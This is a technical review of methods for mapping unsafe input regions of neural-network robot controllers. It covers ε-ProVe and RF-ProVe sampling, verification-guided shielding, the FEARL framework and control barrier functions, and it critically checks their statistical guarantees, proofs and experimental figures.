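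RF-ProVe uses decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is $x_1$ less than 0.3?" and assigns each input to a final group, called a leaf. Because each question compares a single input with a fixed number, every leaf is a box. To find the unsafe inputs of a controller, the method works as follows:

1. Draw 20,000 random points from the region to search and label each one by running the network.
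2. Train many decision trees, each on a random resample of these points. A tree asks at most five questions on the way to a leaf and chooses them to separate safe points from unsafe ones.
3. From each tree, take the leaves that contain only unsafe points.
4. Draw 1,379 new points from each of these boxes. Keep the box if all of them are unsafe, and discard it otherwise.
5. Remove any box that lies entirely inside another.
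6. Estimate the coverage with 10,000 fresh points, and stop when it reaches the target.

The fourth step is necessary because a leaf with few points can look pure by chance. If a box is only 80 per cent unsafe, ten points sampled from it will all be unsafe about 11 per cent of the time, and a large collection of trees has many small leaves.

Marzari and colleagues measured the effect of this step by running the method with and without it. Adding new points reduced the share of the returned volume with the wrong label from 3.54 to 0.3 per cent on a simulated lunar lander and from 3.43 to 0.3 per cent on the formation-flying task. The number of boxes also fell, from 190 to 42 for the lander and from 308 to 136 for the formation task, with almost the same coverage. The extra testing increased the running time from 20 to 59 seconds for the lander and from 39 to 66 seconds for the formation task.

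The algorithm has a shortcut that weakens its guarantee. If a leaf already contains 1,379 training points with the right label, RF-ProVe accepts it without drawing new ones. But the tree's training set the edges of that leaf to exclude points with the wrong label, so the training points are not an independent test. Since the points are spread evenly, a leaf with 1,379 of the 20,000 fills about 7 per cent of the input space. The shortcut therefore applies to the largest leaves, which probably provide much of the coverage.

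A theorem in the survey by Samari and colleagues gives an idea of the size of the problem. It applies when an engineer uses the same $n$ points to choose $v$ numbers and to test the result, in a type of optimisation problem called convex. The condition on $n$ is then

$$\sum_{i=0}^{v}\binom{n}{i}(1-R)^i R^{\,n-i} \le \delta .$$

With $v = 0$, this is the rule $R^n \le \delta$. A box with four inputs has eight edges, and with $v = 8$ the required number of samples rises from 1,379 to about 4,200. Training a tree is not a convex problem, so the true requirement may be higher. Testing every box with new points would be simpler and would add only 1,379 runs of a small network per box.

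The 99.9 per cent confidence also applies to each box separately. Marzari and colleagues give a budget of under 1.5 million new points for 1,024 boxes, which matches 1,379 points per box. If all 1,024 boxes were slightly too impure, the method would wrongly accept about one of them on average. Drawing 2,761 points from each box would raise the confidence for the whole set to 99.9 per cent.

Finally, if the boxes overlap, the whole map can have a larger error than any single box. Suppose ten boxes of equal size all share 99.5 per cent of their volume, and the remaining 0.5 per cent of each lies outside the others and has the wrong label. Each box is 99.5 per cent pure, but together they have an error of 4.8 per cent, because the shared part counts only once. The proof in *On the Probabilistic Learnability* does not account for this, because it equates the sum of the boxes' volumes with the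 volume of their union. The measured error of 0.3 per cent suggests that such extreme overlap did not occur in the experiments, but an engineer should test the final map as a whole.

### The coverage theorems

Both methods come with a theorem that says how much of the true region they find. The theorems assume that this region consists of boxes at least $k\varepsilon$ wide in every direction, where $\varepsilon$ is the width of the smallest box the method can produce and $k$ is at least 3. They promise a coverage of at least

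$$\left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^{d}$$

for $d$ inputs. To see why, imagine a grid of cells with width $\varepsilon$ laid over one of the true boxes. The edges of the box may cut through the outermost cells on either side, so at least $k-2$ out of every $k$ widths consist of whole cells. The method then has to find all the whole cells.

In their proof for ε-ProVe, Marzari and colleagues have to show that the method does not lose a safe cell inside a box labelled unsafe. Such a box may be up to $1-R$ safe, so it could hide a safe cell whose volume $\varepsilon^d$ is no more than $1-R$. The theorem therefore requires $R > 1-\varepsilon^d$. With $R = 0.995$, $\varepsilon$ must exceed $0.005^{1/d}$, which rises quickly with the number of inputs. But $\varepsilon$ can be at most $1/3$, because three such widths have to fit into an input range of length 1.

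For RF-ProVe, Marzari and colleagues instead require each cell to contain enough training points for the 1,379-point test. They set the cell width to $2^{-D}$, where $D$ is the depth of the trees. Each cell then has volume $2^{-Dd}$, so there must be more than $1{,}379 \times 2^{Dd}$ training points. The following table shows what the two theorems require when $R = 0.995$ and $D = 5$.

| Inputs | Narrowest permitted true box, ε-ProVe | Guaranteed coverage for $k=3$ | Training points required, RF-ProVe |
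|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 11% | 1.4 million |
| 3 | 0.51 | 3.7% | 45 million |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.2% | 1.4 billion |
| 5 | 1.04 (impossible) | 0.4% | 46 billion |

With five or more inputs, no region can satisfy the conditions for ε-ProVe at this purity. Raising $R$ helps in principle but requires far more points. If ε-ProVe halves a box 18 times, the smallest boxes have a volume of $2^{-18}$, and the theorem would require about 1.8 million points per box instead of 3,500. The theorem also assumes that each cut leaves at least a fixed fraction of the box on both sides, which the cutting rule in the experiments does not ensure.

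RF-ProVe's theorem requires over a billion training points for four inputs, but Marzari and colleagues used 20,000. The theorem also does not match the algorithm. Isolating a cell of width 1/32 with four inputs takes 20 cuts, five per input, but a tree of depth 5 makes at most five cuts on the way to a leaf. The proof also assumes that every leaf is pure, but a tree limited to five cuts will often have mixed leaves, which RF-ProVe discards. If a cell is instead a typical leaf with a volume of 1/32, its width with four inputs is 0.42, and three such widths do not fit into a range of length 1.

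Slanted boundaries are a problem for both theorems, even with two inputs. The safe region of the one-neuron controller has a diagonal edge, so no finite set of boxes fills it and the assumption fails. The proof for ε-ProVe seems to allow applying the theorem to the largest set of wide boxes that fits inside the region, but the coverage guarantee would then apply only to that smaller set.

These theorems give sufficient conditions, so the methods can work well even when those conditions are not met. Across all the networks in its tests, ε-ProVe missed an average of only 1.27 per cent of the safe area. But that figure was measured, and an engineer who maps a new controller cannot rely on the theorems to predict how much of the safe area a method will find.

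### Estimating coverage from fresh points

The engineer draws new random points from the whole region, runs the network on them, and counts how many of the unsafe points fall inside the boxes labelled unsafe. For the one-neuron controller, about 2,250 of 10,000 points would be unsafe. If the boxes contained 90 per cent of those, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.6 percentage points. If only 0.5 per cent of the inputs were unsafe, there would be about 50 unsafe points, and the standard error would rise to 4.2 percentage points.

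RF-ProVe repeats this estimate as it adds trees and stops as soon as the result reaches the target. The reported coverage is therefore slightly too high on average, because the search is more likely to stop on an overestimate than on an underestimate. On the formation-flying task, Marzari and colleagues report 90.08 per cent for a target of 90, so the true figure may well be below the target. A final estimate using points not used in deciding when to stop would remove the bias.

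The tolerance rule can also guarantee coverage. If the engineer draws points until 1,379 of them are unsafe, and all of these lie inside the boxes, the coverage is at least 99.5 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence. This needs no assumption about the shape of the region. It would take about 6,100 points in total for the one-neuron controller, but about 1.4 billion for a controller with one unsafe input in a million.

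Very small unsafe regions are also hard to find. A region that fills one ten-thousandth of the input space has a 14 per cent chance of containing none of RF-ProVe's 20,000 training points. RF-ProVe would then have no unsafe point there to build a box around, and the coverage estimate would probably not reveal the omission.

Marzari and colleagues also tested RF-ProVe on artificial data with up to 30 inputs, where its coverage stayed above 75 per cent and its error below 5 per cent. This result is less general than it sounds because each box has at most five cuts, so at least 25 of the 30 inputs can take any value in their range. Such boxes suit a region that depends mainly on a few inputs or is large enough to contain very wide boxes, but not a narrow condition on many sensors, such as the box of laser readings that describes an obstacle in front of a robot.

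### Points the controller can never receive

Purity and coverage measure volume, and random points spread evenly over a box may include many inputs that cannot occur. In Particle World, less than 3 per cent of the input space is geometrically possible. Suppose a box labelled safe has the same share of possible inputs, and 0.5 per cent of its volume is unsafe. If all the unsafe inputs are possible, they make up 18 per cent of the inputs the robot could receive in that box.

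The tolerance rule holds for any distribution of points as long as the engineer draws them independently. The engineer can therefore discard impossible points and keep drawing until 1,379 possible ones remain. The guarantee then refers to the share of possible inputs. Discarding impossible points is easy when simple geometry determines which points are possible.

Sampling is harder when the controller has memory. Such a controller uses a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next. The hidden state summarises what the controller has sensed and done so far, and most combinations of numbers do not correspond to any real history. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that sampling hidden states uniformly therefore gives inaccurate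 results. Their method records hidden states produced by the policy, trains a classifier to recognise similar ones, and estimates how often the policy misbehaves in the states that the classifier accepts. The estimate depends on how well the classifier separates possible histories from impossible ones, and it could leave out a dangerous history that never arose during data collection.

### Grids that give a proof

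Points can also prove that a whole box is safe if the network's output cannot change too quickly. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number $L$, its Lipschitz constant, such that moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $Lr$. Suppose that $m$ is positive for unsafe inputs and that every input in the box lies within a distance $\rho$ of some tested point $x_i$. The whole box is safe if

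$$\max_i m(x_i) + L\rho \le 0 .$$

For the one-neuron controller, $m$ changes by at most the sum of the changes in the two inputs, so $L$ is 1 when distance is measured as that sum. In the quadrant where $x_1$ is at least 0.5 and $x_2$ is at most 0.5, the margin at the centre, $(0.75, 0.25)$, is $0.1 - 0.75 = -0.65$. Every point in the quadrant lies within 0.5 of the centre, so the margin is at most −0.15 everywhere. Evaluating the centre is therefore enough to prove the quadrant safe, whereas sampling 1,379 random points would leave up to 0.5 per cent of it in doubt.

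The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) gives a theorem for grid search with $(1/\epsilon)^d$ points, where $\epsilon$ is the spacing and $d$ is the number of inputs. At a spacing of 0.1, a grid needs 100 points for two inputs, 100 million for Particle World's eight inputs, and $10^{22}$ for the navigation networks' 22 inputs. The spacing also has to shrink near the boundary of the unsafe region, where the margin approaches zero, so a grid leaves an undecided band, as bound propagation does.

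A large Lipschitz constant requires an even finer grid, and a tight constant is difficult to compute, as *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) notes. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) derives tighter constants for neural networks and separately rewrites the condition to be checked. In one example, the rewritten condition allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. With three inputs, this would cut the number of points by a factor of more than 200,000.

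Random points can replace the grid. Samari and colleagues explain that, with a Lipschitz constant, the guarantee no longer has to allow for a share of violations and is qualified only by its confidence level. The engineer could then say, for example, with 99.9 per cent confidence that the box contains no unsafe inputs. But the points would have to be dense enough to leave no large gaps, which is no easier than building a grid when there are many inputs.

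### Letting a verifier check the boxes

In their survey, Marzari and colleagues describe ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe as giving up soundness to gain scalability. An engineer can recover some of the soundness by using sampling only to propose boxes and a verifier to check them, as in Li and colleagues' method, which weights boxes by probability.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses a method modelled on RF-ProVe to train a certificate, a function that should mark a safe and forward invariant set. The program looks for boxes of states where the certificate is wrong, samples points from them, checks each point exactly, and trains the certificate on the confirmed violations. When the boxes no longer yield enough violations, it searches near those already found. After several rounds without a new violation, it calls a formal verifier, which either proves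 the certificate correct or returns another counterexample.

An impure box only wastes some samples, because the exact check discards the harmless points. Low coverage slows the procedure more, because the verifier has to find any region the boxes miss where the certificate is wrong, and each failed proof requires a long computation and another round of training. Neither error can put a false certificate into the safety filter if the verifier is sound and the model of the system is accurate.

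## Switching on a shield only where safety is not proved

Running a shield at every step made each Particle World episode take more than thirty times as long to compute. Corsi and colleagues avoid some of this extra computation with verification-guided shielding, which leaves the shield off where a verifier has proved the policy safe.

### What the shield does at each step

*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) develops this type of shield for rules about numbers. The engineer writes the rules in temporal logic, a formal language with expressions such as "always" and "at the next step". A program then works out which outputs obey the rules now and leave at least one permitted output available at every later step, whatever inputs arrive. The shield replaces any other output.

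In one example, the environment supplies a whole number $x$ at each step and the policy outputs a whole number $y$. If $x$ is below 10, the next $y$ must be above 9. If $x$ is 10 or more, the current $y$ must be at most $x$. Suppose $x$ is 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10 over five steps, and the policy outputs 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The first four outputs are allowed. At the fifth step, $y$ must be above 9 because the previous $x$ was 5, and at most 10 because the current $x$ is 10. The shield therefore replaces 11 with 10, the only whole number that satisfies both conditions.

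The shield has to evaluate the rules at every step and, when it overrides, search for numbers that satisfy all of them at once.

### From boxes to a switch

Verification-guided shielding has five steps, of which only the last takes place at runtime:

1. ε-ProVe splits the input space into boxes and uses random points to label each box safe or unsafe.
2. The verifier Marabou checks every box labelled safe. If it finds a counterexample, the box joins the unsafe ones.
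3. A clustering program merges groups of unsafe boxes into larger regions.
4. Another program encodes these regions as a compact logical formula.
5. At runtime, the robot tests whether its current input lies in the encoded set. If so, the shield checks the policy's action. If not, the robot carries out the action unchecked.

The guarantee depends on the second step because Marabou, unlike ε-ProVe, cannot miss a small unsafe part of a box. Boxes labelled unsafe don't need this check, since the shield will be running there anyway. In the published algorithm, a box changes its label only when Marabou returns a counterexample, so if Marabou ran out of time, the box would stay labelled safe without a proof. An engineer should label such boxes unsafe, along with any that ε-ProVe left undecided.

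Clustering is necessary because the map is so large. Corsi and colleagues obtained about 60,000 unsafe boxes, and a program that searches the list must make at least one comparison per box to confirm that an input lies in none of them. The Particle World network needs only 448 multiplications to choose an action, so searching the list could easily take longer than running the policy.

Merging cells into larger boxes can make the shield run where the policy is already safe. For the one-neuron controller, three rounds of splitting left 18 of 64 equal cells not proved safe, or 28.1 per cent of the square. Two larger boxes can replace these 18 cells. One covers obstacle distances up to 0.125 in the lower half of the square, where the goal is near, and the other covers obstacle distances up to 0.625 in the upper half. Together they contain 24 cells, so the shield also runs in six cells where the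 policy is safe. A single box around all 18 would contain 40 cells.

A poor choice of clusters wastes computing time, but the shield still covers every unsafe input as long as each merged region contains all the boxes it replaces. Some clustering algorithms discard isolated items as noise, which would break this guarantee unless the discarded boxes were put back.

The symbolic step can shorten the test further. The two boxes have eight bounds in total, but those at 0 and 1 can be dropped because every input is between 0 and 1. The lower box can also extend upwards, because the other box already contains the added area. The whole set reduces to "$x_1 \le 0.125$, or $x_1 \le 0.625$ and $x_2 \ge 0.5$", which takes at most three comparisons.

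### What it costs and what it saves

The networks in the experiments had two layers of 16 or 32 neurons. Splitting took 4 to 8 minutes, and the formal check took another 1.4 to 2.3 hours on a cluster with 160 processors. This amounts to up to 370 processor-hours and would take one to two days on an eight-core computer. The engineer has to do both steps once for each trained policy.

The following table gives the computing time per episode as a multiple of the time without a shield.

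| Benchmark | Shield always on | Shield on only in unsafe regions | Basis for leaving it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 | 13–22 | Proof by Marabou |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8 | 1.5–3.6 | Sampling by ε-ProVe |

Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal check in Mapless Navigation, so the figures there look better but come with a weaker guarantee. A small part of the boxes labelled safe may be unsafe, and the shield is off there. They also left the symbolic step out of the timed runs, so the results do not show whether the formula makes the test faster in practice.

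In Particle World, the method roughly halves the computing time, but an episode still takes at least 13 times as long as without a shield. Much of this extra time is avoidable in principle. If the shield ran only at the 5 to 11 per cent of steps where it changes an action, and looking up the input took no time, an episode would take 2.5 to 5.3 times as long. The difference must come from checking actions that were already safe and from the lookup.

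These multiples are also large because the policy is tiny. Even forty times the running time of a 484-parameter network may be short enough for a robot that has a tenth of a second to choose each action. The engineer could then leave the shield on all the time and skip the map.

### Conditions on the guarantee

With the formal check in place, every action either comes from a box that Marabou has proved safe or passes through the shield. The robot therefore always obeys the written rules, but those rules do not cover every collision.

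Ignoring violations below a given margin, as Corsi and colleagues do, can leave the shield off in a box containing inputs where the wrong action scores only slightly higher than the others. To rule this out, the engineer has to set the margin to zero, or slightly below zero so that near-ties also count as unsafe.

The shield must also have a safe action to choose. In Particle World it always does, because the robot stands still if all four outputs are zero. In Mapless Navigation, a front reading below 0.17 breaks the rule even if the robot stands still, so the shield has no safe action unless the robot can reverse. The specification has to exclude such readings.

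Rules that can leave no permitted output are called unrealizable, and they are easy to write by accident. If $y$ had to be less than $x$ in the example above, instead of at most $x$, an input of 5 followed by 10 would require a whole number above 9 and below 10. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, report that specifications for such shields are often unrealizable and that the shield then gives no guarantee. Their tool searches for a short sequence of inputs for which every possible response breaks a rule. In an example with smaller numbers, an $x$ below 2 requires the next $y$ to be above 1, and an $x$ of 2 or more requires $y$ to be less than $x$. The tool first establishes that no single input is enough, then returns the sequence 1, 2, from which the engineer can see which rules conflict.

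A map of single inputs also cannot handle some rules about consecutive steps. Suppose the policy outputs 6 whenever $x$ is 10, and this is allowed if the previous input was 15 but forbidden if it was 5. The map then has no correct label for 10. The engineer would have to add the previous input as another dimension, and the shield would have to track inputs even while switched off. Corsi and colleagues did not face this problem because the rules in both benchmarks concern one step at a time.

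After the controller is retrained, the shield has to run at every step until the engineer has remade the map. The engineer can probably start from the old boxes, since Marabou can check them against the new network without sampling again.

Experiments by Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, suggest how much of an earlier map of unsafe states might still hold after a controller is changed. Their controllers divide the state space into finitely many cells and assign one action to each. On a cruise-control task, retraining the controllers on failures found by a verifier changed the action in 97 per cent of the cells on average, while their own method, ReachECO, changed 8 per cent. ReachECO gives selected cells a new action by adding a small digital circuit to the controller, and leaves every other cell unchanged. Kresse and colleagues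 compare the result to a shield built into the controller, which needs no separate check at runtime. However, the exact patches depend on this type of controller, and the tests covered only systems with few state variables.

### Splitting a large controller in two

No current verifier can analyse a robot policy with hundreds of millions of parameters. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore divides the policy so that only a small part needs a map of unsafe states. Its framework, FEARL, is meant for robots controlled by foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of text and images and then adapted to a task.

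The large part, the Controller, receives the camera image and an instruction such as "move to the red circle". It condenses them into a context, a list of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small part, the Safety module, chooses the action using this context and readings from a few safety sensors, such as laser distances or the robot's position. It has two layers of 32 neurons. In one version, the Controller is based on a model with about 256 million parameters, while the Safety module has about 2,000.

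The rules refer only to the safety sensors, for example "do not drive forward if the readings in front are all below 0.2 metres". But the map covers every combination of sensor readings and context. If the Safety module satisfies the rules throughout a box, it does so for every context in that box, including any that the Controller computed incorrectly from the image. The context must be bounded because the method can only split a finite region.

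Corsi, Kim and Fox use an extended version of ε-ProVe with 3,500 points per box and do not check its results with a formal verifier. The regions they call certified may therefore be up to 0.5 per cent unsafe. They state a confidence of 99.99 per cent, which holds for the whole map if ε-ProVe tests no more than about 4,200 boxes. With up to 20 successive cuts, it could test as many as 2.1 million boxes, which would lower the confidence to about 95 per cent.

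The framework was tested in simulation in a simple two-dimensional arena, on a wheeled robot indoors and on a four-legged robot outdoors. The indoor task had two versions, one with a custom controller and one with SmolVLA, an existing model that turns images and instructions into robot actions.

| Task | Sensor + context inputs | Certified share | Mapping time | Violations without shield | Success without → with shield | Actions replaced |
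|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 2 + 64 | 99.4% | 23 s | 0% | 100% → 100% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom | 11 + 12 | 78.9% | 25 min | 1.3% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 11 + 16 | 91.2% | 45 min | 2.7% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 3 + 128 | 82.7% | 55 min | 1.6% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 0.74% |

No test had a violation when the shield was on outside the certified region. The policies still learned their tasks despite the division, though Corsi, Kim and Fox do not compare them with undivided policies of the same size.

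The certified shares are harder to interpret. Each indoor rule applies only when two or three particular laser readings are all below 0.2 metres, on a scale that goes up to 3 metres. If readings are spread evenly, a single one is that low with probability 1/15, so the five rules together apply to less than 1 per cent of the input space. Any network would obey them in the other 99 per cent, so in this task an engineer could have identified that much of the space as safe, with certainty, by reading the rules. ε-ProVe certified only 78.9 and 91.2 per cent, perhaps because it ran out of cuts before separating the small regions where the rules apply.

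Switching the shield on only where safety is not proved probably saves little time here. With three possible actions and five simple rules, checking an action takes a few comparisons, and Corsi, Kim and Fox report no runtime savings. They value the map mainly because it shows before deployment where the shield might alter the policy.

### How much the certified share predicts

Three propositions connect the size of the certified region to the robot's behaviour. The one about safety bounds the rate of violations, $\beta$, by

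$$\beta \le \rho\,\bar d\,\mu ,$$

where $\rho$ is the permitted unsafe share of the certified region, $\mu$ is the region's volume as a share of the input space, and $\bar d$ measures how unevenly the robot visits the space. If the robot visited all inputs equally often, $\bar d$ would be 1. For the custom indoor policy, the violation rate would then be at most 0.005 × 0.789, or 0.4 per cent.

A real robot's inputs are far less evenly spread than this. The context in that task includes three numbers that encode which of three targets the robot should reach, and they take essentially only three combinations of values. The inputs that occur therefore fill almost none of the volume, which makes $\bar d$ enormous. The resulting bound is correct, but it exceeds 100 per cent and so gives no useful limit.

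The bound on lost performance has a similar weakness. Under this bound, shielding lowers the expected return by at most $T\,\bar d\,\mu' R_{\max}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, $\mu'$ the uncertified share and $R_{\max}$ the highest possible return. With 500 steps, an uncertified share of 0.211 and a highest return of 1, the permitted loss is over 100 even if $\bar d$ is 1. The measurements also do not support using the certified share to predict disruption. The SmolVLA policy had a larger certified region than the custom indoor policy, yet its success rate fell by about 12 percentage points under the shield, compared with about 2 for the custom policy.

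### The indoor rules and the physical robot

The indoor rules can also leave the shield without a safe action. The robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward, but it cannot stop or reverse. One rule forbids turning left or driving forward when the two beams at 18 and 36 degrees to the left both read less than 0.2 metres. A matching rule for the two beams on the right forbids turning right or driving forward. When the robot faces a flat wall 0.16 metres away or closer, all four beams read less than 0.2 metres, so the two rules together forbid every action.

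The robot can obey every rule and still reach a position where no action is permitted. At 0.195 metres from the wall, the beams at 18 degrees still read slightly more than 0.2 metres, so no rule applies and the robot may drive forward by its usual 0.063 metres. It is then 0.132 metres from the wall and has no permitted action left. The arena and outdoor rules avoid this flaw because they always leave the robot a way to turn or move back inwards.

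The shield can also miss thin obstacles. Its rule for obstacles straight ahead applies only when the middle beam and both of its neighbours give low readings. At a distance of 0.2 metres, the neighbouring beams are about 6 centimetres to either side of the middle one. A chair leg that only the middle beam detects triggers no rule, and the robot may drive into it without the shield intervening.

Corsi, Kim and Fox also ran a version of the indoor policy on a physical robot, without retraining it. The robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield, and collided in 5 of 18 episodes (27.8 per cent) without it. The success rate was 61.1 per cent in both cases. If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall among the unshielded episodes only about 2 per cent of the time, so the shield very probably helped. But 18 episodes without a collision are compatible with a true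 collision rate of up to 15 per cent. The shield also replaced 7.8 per cent of the actions, far more than in simulation.

The map for this robot was weaker than the others because Corsi, Kim and Fox cut the number of points per box from 3,500 to 100 to save time. They still give the permitted unsafe share as 0.5 per cent, with 97.6 per cent confidence. By the tolerance rule, however, a box that is 0.5 per cent unsafe passes a 100-point test about 61 per cent of the time. For 97.6 per cent confidence with 100 points, the permitted unsafe share would have to be about 4 per cent, even for a single box.

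The sensor processing introduces a risk that no map of the network can reveal. The robot's laser scanner takes 1,080 measurements around a full circle, and the software reduces these to the 11 readings that the Safety module expects. It averages about five measurements for each reading, so it ignores roughly nine tenths of the measurements in front of the robot. When a beam returns no valid measurement, the software enters the maximum of 3 metres. An obstacle that does not reflect the laser therefore registers as open space for both the policy and the shield. Entering zero would be safer, but the robot would then have to stop or turn away whenever a measurement dropped out, and the present rules give it no way to stop.

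## Building a control barrier function from enumerated regions

Verification-guided shielding uses a map only to decide when the shield runs. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues use enumerated unsafe regions to define the set that a control barrier function protects. In their experiments, robots that collided without the barrier function no longer collided when it was used. However, their argument does not show that the set is forward invariant, and some of the printed equations are almost certainly not the ones used on the robots.

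*Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) notes that writing a barrier function often takes a lot of domain knowledge, and that the engineer does not know in advance how large the safe set could be. A computed list of the regions where a policy fails might supply some of that knowledge.

### From logged collisions to corrected velocities

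Marzari and colleagues worked with a TurtleBot3, which is a small wheeled robot, and a motorised boat for monitoring water. The policy receives 15 distance readings, the robot's own position and orientation, and the distance and direction of the target. It outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. The method works as follows:

1. During training, record the policy's input and action whenever the robot collides.
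2. After training, choose by hand a neighbourhood around each recorded input and write a rule against the recorded action.
3. Run ε-ProVe in each neighbourhood to find the boxes in which the finished policy breaks the rule.
4. Remove these boxes from the set of permitted states.
5. Define a barrier function that is meant to be zero or positive on the states that remain.
6. At runtime, find the smallest change to the policy's two speeds that satisfies the barrier condition.

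The neighbourhoods can be very small, so they may miss similar situations, just as narrow hand-written rules do. In one illustration, the boat is close to the coast and must not turn left. The neighbourhood limits three readings to intervals 0.1, 0.15 and 0.17 wide and four others to values between 0.9 and 1, so it contains about one in four million combinations of the seven readings.

The second step also assumes that inputs close to a collision are likely to be dangerous. Marzari (2026), in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, states this assumption for a related training method but drops it for power grids, where the dynamics are so nonlinear that the method uses only the exact recorded values. The assumption does less harm in the barrier method because ε-ProVe tests the nearby inputs instead of assuming they are unsafe, though it still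 determines which inputs are tested.

The barrier function compares two distances:

$$h(x) = \lVert p - p_{\text{obs}}\rVert^2 - d_{\text{safe}}^2, \qquad d_{\text{safe}} = \max\bigl(\sigma,\; \lVert p - p_{\text{area}}\rVert^2\bigr).$$

Here $p$ is the robot's position, $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the position of an obstacle that the sensors detect, and $p_{\text{area}}$ is the centroid of an enumerated unsafe area. The engineer sets the minimum distance $\sigma$ by hand, based on the precision of the sensors. The robot counts as safe while it is at least $d_{\text{safe}}$ away from the obstacle.

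Let $v$ and $\omega$ be the policy's forward and turning speeds, $v_c$ and $\omega_c$ the corrections, and $\theta$ the direction in which the robot is facing. For the TurtleBot3, the filter minimises $v_c^2 + \omega_c^2$ subject to

$$2(p-p_{\text{obs}})^{\top}\begin{bmatrix}\cos\theta\\ \sin\theta\end{bmatrix}(v+v_c) \;+\; 2(p-p_{\text{obs}})^{\top}\begin{bmatrix}-\sin\theta\\ \cos\theta\end{bmatrix}(\omega+\omega_c) \;+\; \alpha\,h(x) \;\ge\; 0 .$$

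The first two terms are supposed to give the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ sets how fast $h$ may shrink. If the policy's own speeds satisfy the inequality, both corrections are zero.

Suppose the robot is at the origin and faces along the first axis, with an obstacle 0.4 metres ahead and 0.3 metres to the left. The obstacle is 0.5 metres away. With a safe distance of 0.3 metres, $h$ is $0.25 - 0.09 = 0.16$. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the condition becomes

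$$-0.8\,(v+v_c) - 0.6\,(\omega+\omega_c) + 0.16 \ge 0 .$$

The policy's command is to drive straight ahead at 0.3 metres per second, which makes the left side of the inequality −0.08. The smallest correction that brings it up to zero is $v_c = -0.064$ and $\omega_c = -0.048$. The robot slows to 0.236 metres per second and turns slightly to the right, away from the obstacle.

The boat needs another stage because its motors produce thrust and cannot set its speed directly. In this stage, a model predictive controller simulates the next few moments of the boat's motion and chooses the thrusts, within the motors' limits, that best follow the corrected speeds. The barrier program does not include these limits, whereas the standard program that Guerrier and colleagues describe also requires the corrected action to be one that the system can carry out.

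### No collisions in simulation or on the real robot

Marzari and colleagues trained policies with three versions of PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The plain version received no information about collisions. The second penalized the policy 0.01 of reward for colliding, and the third, a constrained version called PPOLag, set a collision limit of zero. They trained each version with 15 random seeds on two simulated tasks. In one, the TurtleBot3 drove through an indoor space cluttered with static obstacles. In the other, the boat faced drift, sensor noise and outside disturbances.

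All three versions, including PPOLag, still had collisions at the end of training. On the water, the penalised and constrained policies collided less often than plain PPO but also reached the target less often. With the barrier, every type of policy had no collisions in its 100 evaluation trajectories and reached the target more often than without it.

Marzari and colleagues chose the three best PPOLag policies for the physical TurtleBot3. Over ten trajectories, the barrier raised the success rate from 72.7 to 100 per cent and lowered the collision rate from 24.9 per cent to zero.

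Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26 per cent, slightly higher than the 24.9 per cent rate without the barrier. A robot with a 24.9 per cent collision rate would have about a 6 per cent chance of completing ten runs without a collision. The barrier therefore probably helped, but the physical test alone is weak evidence of how much.

The number of runs behind these percentages is also unclear. Neither 72.7 nor 24.9 per cent is possible with ten runs, which give multiples of 10 per cent, or with 30 runs (ten for each policy), which give multiples of 3.3 per cent. If the barrier was on for 30 runs, the upper limit on its collision rate would fall to 9.5 per cent. The simulations are stronger evidence, since 100 runs without a collision put the upper limit at about 3 per cent for the situations tested.

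Marzari and colleagues also credit the barrier with freeing robots that had got stuck, but the physical test provides little evidence for this. Without the barrier, successes and collisions add up to 97.6 per cent of runs, so at most 2.4 per cent ended in some other way, such as getting stuck. Preventing collisions is enough to explain most of the higher success rate.

The program also does not free a robot that is standing still inside the safe set. If both speeds are zero, the first two terms vanish and the condition holds whenever $h$ is at least zero, so the program makes no correction. Earlier corrections might keep a robot from getting stuck by taking it along a different path, or the program might move it away from an obstacle when $h$ is negative. Marzari and colleagues did not test which of these happened in the simulations.

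### A compact set need not be invariant

Marzari and colleagues base their argument for the safe set on one proposition. Each neighbourhood is compact, which for a set of numerical readings means that it is bounded and includes its own edges. They reason that removing a finite number of closed boxes leaves it compact, and that the union of the remaining pieces is therefore a valid safe set for a control barrier function.

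The claim about compactness is false as stated. Removing the closed interval from 0.4 to 0.6 from the interval from 0 to 1 also removes the points 0.4 and 0.6, so each remaining piece is missing an endpoint. Removing only the interior of each box fixes this.

The larger problem is that the proposition includes no condition on the system's velocity. Compactness describes the shape of a set, but forward invariance also depends on how the system moves. A robot that drives along a line at a constant 0.1 metres per second will leave a one-metre interval within ten seconds, although the interval is compact. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) quotes the relevant theorem. A closed set is forward invariant exactly when the system's velocity at every boundary point lies in the set's tangent cone, which roughly means that the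 velocity does not point out of the set.

For the TurtleBot3, the conclusion holds even if the safe set is not compact, as long as the set consists of positions. The model in the study lets the robot stop at once, so the robot can stay in the set by standing still.

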